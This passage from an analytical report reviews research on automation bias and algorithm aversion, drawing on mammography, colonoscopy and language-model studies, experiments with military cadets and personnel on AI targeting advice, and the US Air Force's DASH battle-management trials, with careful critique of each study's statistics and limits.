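Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that the evidence comes mostly from students doing laboratory tasks they could learn in a few hours. Only four of the 18 experiments used other participants, and Jamieson and Skraaning found little sign of the predicted pattern in those four. In their own experiment, licensed nuclear operators worked in a full control-room simulator with four degrees of automated procedures. More automation improved the operators'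 situation awareness and did not change their performance or workload. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) developed the argument in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*.

Some of the researchers behind the meta-analysis replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues). They accept that the degree of automation had no effect in the nuclear experiment, but deny that this tests the trade-off. Their objection is reasonable, because if extra automation doesn't improve routine performance, there is little reason to expect it to worsen performance when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning's comparison also has only one result from non-students on taking a task back after a failure, from an experiment with air traffic controllers that found no relation with the degree of automation.

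The critics are still right that nobody has shown how far the trade-off applies to experienced staff in complex jobs. Experts may understand a process well enough to stay involved while software carries out parts of it. Their work is also harder to place on a scale of automation levels. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on airlines that had written fixed levels of automation into their policies. Several dropped the levels because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that do not fit a single scale. A targeting officer's system would be just as hard to place if it found objects automatically, left their identification to an analyst and then ranked weapons.

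The simpler claim that faulty automation harms professionals' work has better support. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*, found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than without it, and that their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. Performance tended to be worse when the automation missed conflicts than when it raised false alarms, though this difference was marginal.

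### Doctors, average results and new errors

Radiologists reading mammograms, like analysts checking satellite images, look for rare and sometimes faint signs in pictures that software may already have marked. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had set the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

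| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers gave the correct grade only 46 per cent of the time when the suggestion was wrong. That figure is uncertain because only five of the 27 readers were in this group. The researchers chose the errors, so the result does not depend on how good AI was in 2023. The study measured how radiologists responded to wrong suggestions and did not measure how often a real system would make them.

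*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women in ordinary screening to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, AI estimated each scan's risk, sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

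Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent under the standard procedure, with no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, though chance could explain that difference. In the trial's interim results, AI had cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. The trial is much stronger evidence than any laboratory simulation that people can work well with AI on a task where misses are dangerous.

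The two mammography results are compatible. Radiologists can be badly misled by wrong suggestions and still find more cancers overall if wrong suggestions are rare enough, or if the software finds enough cancers that people would have missed. Suppose two radiologists would have found 74 of 100 cancers. With AI, they might find 12 of the other 26 but miss 6 of the 74. The total would rise to 80, but six women would have cancers missed that the old procedure would have found. A randomised trial cannot identify those six, because each woman goes through only one of the procedures.

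The Swedish procedure also used AI to decide which scans needed more human attention, which is different from adding a recommendation to every case. An armed force that wanted similar success would need to copy this division of work, including the use of two readers for the riskiest scans, as well as buy an accurate classifier.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, most of them with AI that is now outdated. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are worse at a task than the AI have trouble telling which of its answers to overrule.

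Long use of a system may also weaken the skill that an operator needs to overrule it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find polyps during bowel examinations. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

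A fall of about a fifth among doctors who had each done more than 2,000 examinations is worrying, and it appeared quickly. But the study compared clinics before and after AI was introduced and did not assign doctors at random. The number of examinations also rose after the introduction, so tiredness or haste could explain part of the fall, as could differences between the patients. The doctors may also have lost a habit of searching rather than the ability to search, and a habit could return within days. Deskilling is a plausible explanation, but the study cannot rule out these alternatives.

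If the effect is real, an imagery analyst who normally sees marked pictures could do worse when a network fails than before the markings were introduced. Analysts who work with Maven every day could also become worse at judging its output, which would be hard to notice as long as the system was right.

### Explanations and language models

A common proposal is to have software explain its advice so that people can tell when to reject it, but the results are mixed. In a simulated mission-planning task in 2024, people judged automated recommendations more accurately and faster when the display showed more of the reasoning behind them. Labeling the automation as "somewhat" or "highly" confident gave no overall benefit, although people used the labels.

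Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested 308 people who answered factual questions with a language model's help. Participants were more likely to accept the model's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

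An explanation seems to help when it makes the answer easier to check. If a display shows how far each vehicle is from its target, the user can see that the recommended one is further away. A paragraph of reasons may be as hard to verify as the answer itself, while making the answer sound better supported. In a target folder, a link to the original image and its date is therefore likely to be more useful than a well-written summary of why the object is a launcher.

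In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that users overestimated the accuracy of language models when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations increased users' confidence even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own estimate of its certainty, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

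Trained professionals also accept convincing errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave six written cases and advice from a language model to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, and the others scored 85 per cent. The trial was small and involved no real patients, but it shows that general knowledge of AI does not by itself protect people from a convincing mistake.

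People can also fail to get a correct answer from a model that is able to give it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used their ordinary methods, such as a search engine. Users left out important details and did not always pick the correct suggestion from several.

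The models in these experiments are now old, and current ones make fewer mistakes, but the findings about how people use them are likely to last longer. A developer's tests with complete questions do not show what happens when a tired staff officer enters an incomplete one. Users who see fewer mistakes also get less practice in recognising them, which could make each remaining mistake harder to catch.

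In intelligence work, language models also worsen the problem of merged outputs that the ICRC raised. A summary of 40 reports may present a radar track and a rumour with equal confidence, or omit the one report that the launcher moved yesterday. To find the omission, the analyst would have to read all 40 reports, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

### How far the results apply to military work

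The students in these experiments were new to their tasks and had no career or comrades to think about, which is a reason to doubt that military staff would make errors at the same rates. It is a weaker reason to doubt that military staff show automation bias at all, because radiologists, other doctors and air traffic controllers also do worse when their aids are wrong. The next section covers experiments with soldiers and cadets, which test this more directly.

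Higher stakes could make people more or less careful in checking automated advice. A student loses nothing by following a false instruction, while an officer who knows that a mistake may kill a family might check more carefully. But the same officer may also believe that delay will get soldiers killed, and so check less. The Swedish trial is reassuring on this point because its radiologists were making real decisions about women's health, but they worked in an established screening programme and were not under fire.

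People can become more careful with automated advice when they are tired, at least over one night. In the Berlin experiment, another 16 students received the wrong diagnosis after more than 20 hours awake, and only one followed it, compared with 7 of the 16 who received it during the day. Across the night sessions, students checked 97 per cent of the relevant readings, against 92 per cent in the day sessions, and took about three seconds longer over each diagnosis. They seem to have known that they were impaired and compensated for it.

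The tired students compensated for their fatigue but responded more slowly on a second task, and those with the more automated aid had more trouble diagnosing faults without it. Each student saw only one wrong diagnosis, so the difference between seven and one could easily shrink in a larger experiment. The result does not show that a targeting cell will check advice better after three weeks of broken sleep, with several other jobs to do.

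Reliability also differs. The aids in these laboratories were usually right, and the danger was that people would stop checking them. Where most alerts are false, as in the previous section's example, the cry-wolf effect is more likely. An armed force can have both problems at once if analysts dismiss most of the raw alerts and commanders accept, without checking, the few that reach them in a neatly presented report.

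None of these experiments included an enemy. The researchers decided when the aid would fail, and in Skitka's experiment they guaranteed that the gauges would be right. An opponent who learns which detections analysts accept without checking can use decoys to produce them, and can try to corrupt the other sensors too. People who fail to use a perfect independent check in a laboratory may use an imperfect one even less in war, although expecting deception may also make them more suspicious.

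Medicine's greatest advantage is that doctors can later check whether a diagnosis was right. They can compare a scan with a biopsy and follow women for years to find the cancers that screening missed, which let the Swedish researchers test both kinds of error. No army could run an equivalent trial of strikes, but it could mix some wrong labels into a test on past cases with known outcomes. This would measure how often analysts accept a bad detection, though not how often the system produces one in the field.

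## Experiments and surveys with soldiers and cadets

The students and doctors in earlier experiments often accepted wrong automated advice that they could have checked. More recent experiments with cadets and serving soldiers mostly found less reliance on machines. West Point cadets seldom switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike recommended by software than one recommended by a human officer. Civilians on a simulated drone mission, by contrast, reversed most of their decisions when a robot disagreed with them at random.

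### Cadets identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They began with five practice rounds that had feedback and no time limit. In the ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. After answering, they usually received advice and could change their answer.

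The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in training. They chose at random whether the advice would be right or wrong, regardless of the description.

Kahn and colleagues measured reliance on AI using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features.

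| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer that the AI recommended | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted rate of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate how often wrong advice misled participants. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of all rounds had AI advice, which gives roughly 519 easier rounds with advice. The total of 516 therefore seems to include all of these, and the advice was right in about half of them. The last row of the table counts only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and knowledge of AI. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for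 the public.

Even 8.3 per cent probably understates how often cadets who started with the right answer abandoned it, because some cadets would already have been wrong and had no reason to switch when the AI agreed with them. Cadets were right 77 per cent of the time in the practice rounds. If they did as well in the test, they abandoned a right answer in about one in ten of the rounds in which the AI wrongly contradicted them.

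The figure of about 45 per cent for rejecting correct advice is harder to interpret. If the advice was right in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, they rejected it in 229 of those 258 rounds, or 89 per cent. In most of the 229, they had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. At their practice accuracy, they would have started with a wrong answer in only about 59 of the 258 rounds and corrected about half of those.

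That estimate is rough, because the test was harder than the practice. But the 45 per cent figure cannot be the share of correct advice that people distrusted. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not separate distrust of the adviser from confidence in one's first answer. Their conclusion that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups is therefore unreliable.

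The difference between cadets and the public in following wrong advice is better established. Kahn and colleagues suggest that it comes from military education and teaching about AI, but accept that they cannot prove this. They did not assign some cadets to receive the training and others to go without it, so the experiment did not test the effect of training.

The cadets differed from the public in many other ways. They were much better at the task. The public got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, about what guessing would achieve, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets also scored higher on an index of AI background, which combines knowledge, familiarity and experience of use (0.41 against 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1). But among people who received wrong advice, neither practice scores nor AI background predicted who would follow it. If knowledge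 of AI had protected the cadets, those who knew more should have followed wrong advice less often.

The two groups also took part at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, and AI tools became much more common in between. Kahn and colleagues matched the public sample to the cadets by limiting it to people aged 25 or under who had attended university, but these people came from nine countries. Of the 529 cadets invited by email, 236 volunteered and completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. They may have been more conscientious than those who ignored the invitation.

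The experiment also measured only errors of commission. Participants always examined the aircraft and answered before receiving any advice, so they could not miss something because the system gave no advice.

Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent of the time when it was not. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference. The young people in the public sample hardly responded to the description. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right. An officer who responds in the same way to a manufacturer's assurances could be badly misled.

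### Knowledge of AI in nine countries

The 702 members of the public came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used the experiment to test whether knowing a little about AI makes people rely on it more than knowing nothing or being an expert does.

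Participants with the least AI background had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from an algorithm. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. The rise was largest for familiarity with AI, which included hearing about it from friends or in the news. As familiarity increased, the chance of changing an answer rose from 19 to 29 per cent, then fell to 22 per cent.

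Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. If the comparison is right, an officer who has read about AI and tried a chatbot may be more easily swayed by AI than one who has done neither. But the researchers did not track people as they learned, so the curve may reflect other differences between people with different levels of knowledge.

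The curve shows how often people changed their answers, whether or not the advice was right, so a fall from 25 to 16 per cent could mean that people with more background rejected more bad advice, more good advice or both. Very few participants scored near the top of the index. Only 25 of about 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly, and three quarters scored below about 0.31.

People in this experiment changed their answers more often when the identification was hard, and less often when they had done well in practice. They followed a human analyst most when the adviser was described as well tested, but preferred the algorithm when the adviser was described as still in training. Attitudes to machine advice therefore vary with the circumstances, even within a ten-minute exercise.

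### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, studies decisions closer to those of a targeting officer. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI-DSS for military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians). Adding explanations reduced the aversion.

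*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) describes a study that Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI decision-support system, but the gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

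The finding is evidence against the assumption, common among legal scholars, that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. But approving fewer strikes when the advice comes from a machine is algorithm aversion only if approving more would have given better results. If the human officers' information was more reliable than the software's, the participants were right to prefer it.

A careful officer could also show the stronger effect at high collateral damage by requiring more certainty, without becoming more suspicious of software. Suppose he believes that a target from a human source is 92 per cent likely to be genuine and one from the software 85 per cent. If he requires 80 per cent certainty, he approves both. If more civilians are nearby and he requires 90 per cent, he approves only the target from the human source. He would be making a mistake only if he had underestimated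 the software.

Comparing how often people approve recommendations from humans and from software also cannot rule out automation bias. People who approve 80 per cent of the human recommendations and 70 per cent of the software's, without checking any, would seem averse to algorithms but would still let through most of the software's errors. To detect this, researchers need to include recommendations they know to be wrong and record whether people reject them.

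### Trainees with labels on the screen

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a 2024 Australian experiment with 81 trainee officers. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon protecting a patrol, watched 12 video clips, and could click the mouse to shoot. A stranger appeared, carrying a weapon in some clips and a camera or phone in others. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

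The trainees were supposed to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether they followed this rule. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they saw themselves, perhaps because the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong.

Trainees' own visual judgement was not always reliable. In one series of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, which predicts the chance of a correct decision, trainees chose correctly about 93 per cent of the time for the rifle at the higher video resolution, but only about 29 per cent for the camera, meaning that they usually shot the person carrying it. Accurate labels could have prevented some of those errors, but they had no detectable effect on decisions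 overall.

The trainees may have distrusted the labels, or they may have hardly read them because they were watching the stranger's hands. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, and 81 people are too few to rule out a modest effect of the labels. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that showing accurate software output on a screen will prevent mistakes.

### A robot that disagreed at random

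The strongest evidence of over-reliance in a simulated strike comes from experiments with civilians. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and 423 adults online. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, all with a symbol marking the people shown as enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

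After participants identified a target, a robot gave its opinion. It agreed with them half the time, regardless of who was right. Participants could then change their identification before choosing whether to fire a missile. Beforehand, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, and the robot had told them that it could make mistakes.

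| | Undergraduates | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final identification correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the robot disagreed with them, online participants were less accurate than chance. The robot's humanlike appearance made little difference. They reversed 67.9 per cent of their identifications when an animated humanoid disagreed, and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine disagreed in a text box.

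The participants still relied partly on their own judgement when responding to the robot. Undergraduates who kept their answer had been 66 per cent confident in it on average, compared with 49 per cent for those who reversed it. Participants in both experiments were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. They were also less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally", which suggests that they were more reluctant to be persuaded to kill than to be persuaded not to.

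Someone who is unsure can reasonably change their answer if the adviser is more accurate. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves and received no feedback that could have corrected this. Their mistake was to assume, without evidence, that the robot was competent.

The rate of disagreement was a clue that the robot might be guessing. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time and an independent adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time would disagree in about 32 per cent of cases, or about four times in 12. This robot disagreed six times in 12, which is the average for a machine that guesses. Few people would notice the difference over 12 decisions, but a headquarters that recorded several hundred decisions could.

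Holbrook and colleagues did not test soldiers or try to imitate real targeting procedures. They also did not compare the machine with a human adviser, so part of the effect may be that unsure people tend to defer to anyone who sounds informed. Their experiment does show that grave consequences, at least imagined ones, are not enough to make people reject bad machine advice.

### What soldiers say about trusting AI

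Surveys are easier to run than experiments, but they measure military personnel's attitudes rather than their decisions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. The survey used a conjoint design, in which respondents judge hypothetical systems whose features the researcher varies at random to estimate how much each feature matters. The officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations.

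In *Trust but verify*, an earlier commentary on working alongside AI in battle, Lushenko (2024) reported that service members doubted the merits of such partnerships in a hypothetical war with an opponent of similar strength. Their trust depended on the machines' technical specifications, how effective they seemed and how they were regulated. According to a version of the article from West Point's Modern War Institute, the experiment varied nine attributes covering how forces would use the technology, for what purpose and under what oversight.

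The results can show an armed force which features would make officers more comfortable with a system, but not whether an officer who says that oversight matters would open the original image before approving a target. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of American cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow as evidence that people in the military can trust AI in principle while holding cautious views on how to use and supervise it. That survey also gives little evidence of what the cadets would do with a particular recommendation.

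Officers may support a technology they do not trust, as Lushenko (2023) argued in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*. An officer might want a system because an enemy has one, but still doubt its advice. The same officer might rely on that advice on a busy night because there are 40 more folders to get through.

In the West Point experiment, cadets scored slightly higher than the public on an index of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59) but followed wrong advice less than half as often. People's scores on the index did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice. Answers to a narrower question, whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans, fit the behaviour better. More cadets disagreed than agreed, by 7 percentage points, while more of the public agreed than disagreed, by 27 points.

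Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US cadets who worked with an adviser on command-and-control exercises for three months. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. In an imaginary war, the cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians would die. The options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with 6 million deaths in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, with 4 million.

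When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with the robot adviser changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with the human. The robot group changed about as often as the human group even though several of its cadets expressed distrust in writing. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again.

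The dilemma had no correct answer, so the shifts cannot be classed as automation bias or algorithm aversion. There was also no group without an adviser, and some cadets might have changed their minds just from reconsidering the question. About two thirds of the cadets ended with their initial choice, and most of the rest became more protective of civilians. The advice influenced cadets, but its effect did not last once the adviser argued the other way.

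### Why over-reliance and aversion both appear

The experiments seem to conflict partly because they asked people to do very different things.

| Study | What participants could check | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | The aircraft's features, with a guide | Changes of answer after advice | Cadets followed little wrong advice |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Intelligence on a proposed strike, in more detail in one condition | Approval of strikes | Lower approval for software, until it gave more detail |
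| Dobos and colleagues | The person in the video | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire | No detectable effect of labels |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Only their memory of a brief image | Changes of answer after advice | Most answers reversed after disagreement |
| Tossell and colleagues | Nothing, as there was no correct answer | Changes of moral choice | About half changed, for robot and human alike |

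The strength of people's own evidence explains much of the pattern. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory and gave way to the advice, while the cadets, who could compare a wing tip with a guide, mostly kept their answers. In the nine-country experiment, people also relied more on advice when the aircraft was harder to identify. The Australian trainees complicate this explanation because they often misjudged the camera but still ignored the labels. People may follow advice when they feel unsure, whether or not they are wrong.

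An analyst who sees a vehicle clearly might therefore give too little weight to software that correctly labels it a tanker, then accept the software's guess about a blurred shape in the next image. The analyst would show both algorithm aversion and automation bias within a minute. The analyst's average reliance on the software over a whole shift could look well balanced even though the analyst was wrong both times.

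The timing of advice also matters. In the aircraft and drone experiments, participants committed to an answer before they received advice, whereas a Maven analyst may see the yellow box before forming any opinion. People who have already answered have a reason to defend their answer, so these experiments may underestimate how much people rely on advice that comes first. The Australian labels were on the screen from the start and still had no detectable effect, but the trainees also had a moving person to look at and a specific rule for opening fire.

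Time pressure does not fully explain how much participants relied on the machine. Holbrook's participants saw the images very briefly but had unlimited time to deliberate, and they relied on the machine most. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds for their first answer and relied on it much less. In the nine-country experiment, the harder rounds combined less time with more obscured aircraft, so the separate effects of time and visibility are unknown. Time may still matter a great deal to a targeting officer, because checking a folder properly takes much longer than comparing two wing tips.

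Higher stakes do not have a consistent effect either. Israeli personnel became more reluctant to follow software when more civilians would be harmed, while Holbrook's participants deferred to it even after seeing pictures of children at risk. The Israeli participants could avoid causing harm by refusing to approve a strike. Holbrook's participants were told that sparing an enemy would also kill civilians, so they had no safe choice. Air defence is more like Holbrook's version, because holding fire can also get people killed.

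The biggest difference between these experiments and military work is the number of decisions people make. Participants in the aircraft, drone and Australian experiments made 10 or 12 each, and much of the advice they saw was wrong. Complacency usually develops after a long run of correct advice. A 12-minute survey did not give cadets the reason to stop checking that an analyst has after accepting 2,000 accurate detections over three months.

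The experiments also cannot show what happened in Gaza. Fortune (2024) reported that anonymous intelligence officers described checks lasting only seconds, but it could not verify their accounts. The Israeli military said it directs strikes only at military targets and operatives. Soldiers who are wary of software in a study could still approve its targets quickly when commanders expect a high rate of strikes, or when a rule sets how much checking to do. Kahn and colleagues similarly warn that procedures can call for staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, even if no individual has automation bias.

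The military studies suggest that automation bias is not inevitable, but they do not show that soldiers are immune to it. The cadets provide the best evidence of resistance to wrong advice, yet even they followed it in about one round in 12 when they could see the evidence against it.

### Whether explanations lead to better decisions

People's decisions can get worse even as they accept more of a system's recommendations, because they may accept more wrong ones as well as more right ones. The Israeli result might still encourage developers to add explanations to increase officers' acceptance. *Black Box Warfare* also reports that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation.

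In a hypothetical example, software nominates 100 targets, 80 of them genuine, and an explanation raises the number that officers approve from 70 to 88.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine targets approved, out of 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong nominations approved, out of 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Cost if both errors are equally bad | 30 | 24 |
| Cost if a false alarm is nine times as bad | 110 | 152 |

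The explanation helps if killing a civilian is as bad as letting a real target escape, because the 12 extra genuine targets outweigh the 6 extra mistakes, but it does harm if killing a civilian is nine times as bad. Measuring only acceptance would show the same improvement in both cases.

The explanation would clearly help if it raised approval of genuine targets and lowered approval of wrong ones. The experiments on language models in the previous section suggest that whether it does so depends on its content. In those experiments, explanations made people accept both right and wrong answers more often, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. Kahn and colleagues also warn that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

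## Field trials with military staffs

In the experiments with cadets and soldiers, each person made a few short decisions with advice that researchers had arranged. In a field trial, working staff use prototype software on a stream of tasks like those in their jobs. Field trials reveal practical problems that would not appear in a laboratory, but they make it harder to tell what caused a result. The US Air Force has run the best-documented series of trials. The best-known claim about labour saved by the Maven Smart System comes from exercises by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps.

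### The DASH trials of 2025

The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) tests software for battle managers, who follow aircraft and targets on screens and direct forces to deal with them. In each two-week round in Las Vegas, programmers from several companies and one military team wrote tools for a single type of decision, and battle managers tried them in simulated combat.

In the first round, in April, US and Canadian battle managers had to work out which actions, from attack to rescue, were possible, permitted and desirable for a given object on the battlefield. In July, the task was to choose the best available weapon for an identified target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes tools that produced ranked lists, often with reasons. In September, both the software and the US, Canadian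 and British staff drew up whole plans.

The official accounts are Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), and Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. They report these results:

| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
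|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Staff with tools decided seven times as fast as staff without | Tools answered in under 10 seconds | Tools answered in under a minute; people took about 19 minutes |
| Quantity | Tools found three times as many valid solutions | Tools gave 30 times as many options | No figure |
| Quality | Tools' errors "on par" with people's | Tools' accuracy "on par" with people's | 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid; 48% of people's |

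None of the three releases defines "valid" or "viable", identifies the assessors or gives the number of plans they scored. Without that number, readers cannot tell how precise the 97 per cent score in DASH 3 is. If the tool got 29 plans right out of 30, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 83 to almost 100 per cent. If it got 970 right out of 1,000, the interval would run from about 96 to 98 per cent. The score is that of the best of several tools, and the release does not give the others' scores.

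The speed figures for DASH 2 are hard to reconcile. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times as fast as people. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the same team, told reporters that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans and people took 16 minutes to produce three. By Claude's figures, the software was 120 times as fast overall and 400 times as fast per plan. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) gives the per-plan figure. Ten plans against three is also far from a thirtyfold difference, so the officers were probably counting different things. The software was clearly much faster, but none of these ratios reliably estimates how much time a staff would save.

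### Why people scored 48 per cent

Ohlund gave several reasons for caution about DASH 3 in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy vessel, and put the participants under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it.

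The software received the same briefing, but the company with the best tool had first standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. The trial therefore compared well-prepared software with people working outside their specialities. The result is still relevant to war, where staffs also face unfamiliar problems and forget things. It does not show that software would beat experienced battle managers at their usual work, or that the software would do as well if the briefing changed an hour before the decision.

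Drawing up options is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If software did all 13 steps and got each right 97 per cent of the time, about 67 per cent of plans would be free of error, assuming errors were independent and went uncorrected. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

The Air Force has since begun to connect tools in this way. In May 2026 it linked three tools that identified objects, matched them with available forces and drew up plans, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026). If each tool were right 97 per cent of the time, all three steps would be right in about 91 per cent of cases.

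### Plans that would not have worked

Claude said that some of the plans from DASH 2 were not completely viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of software that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. The software had overlooked a condition for using a real weapon, so this was not strictly a hallucination, the usual word for a language model's inventions. A battle manager might spot an invented aircraft at once, but to reject the infrared weapon he has to know how its sensor works and what the weather is over the target.

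Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools also produced inaccurate results or failed to recognise certain messages. He took this as a sign that the Air Force should organise its data better. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time. Officials said a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent, but that figure did not come from a test.

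Ohlund reported no hallucinations in DASH 3. But the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added its effects by hand, for example as airfield closures or delays. The 97 per cent figure therefore gives little indication of whether the new tools would have avoided the infrared mistake.

### The tool alone and the person using it

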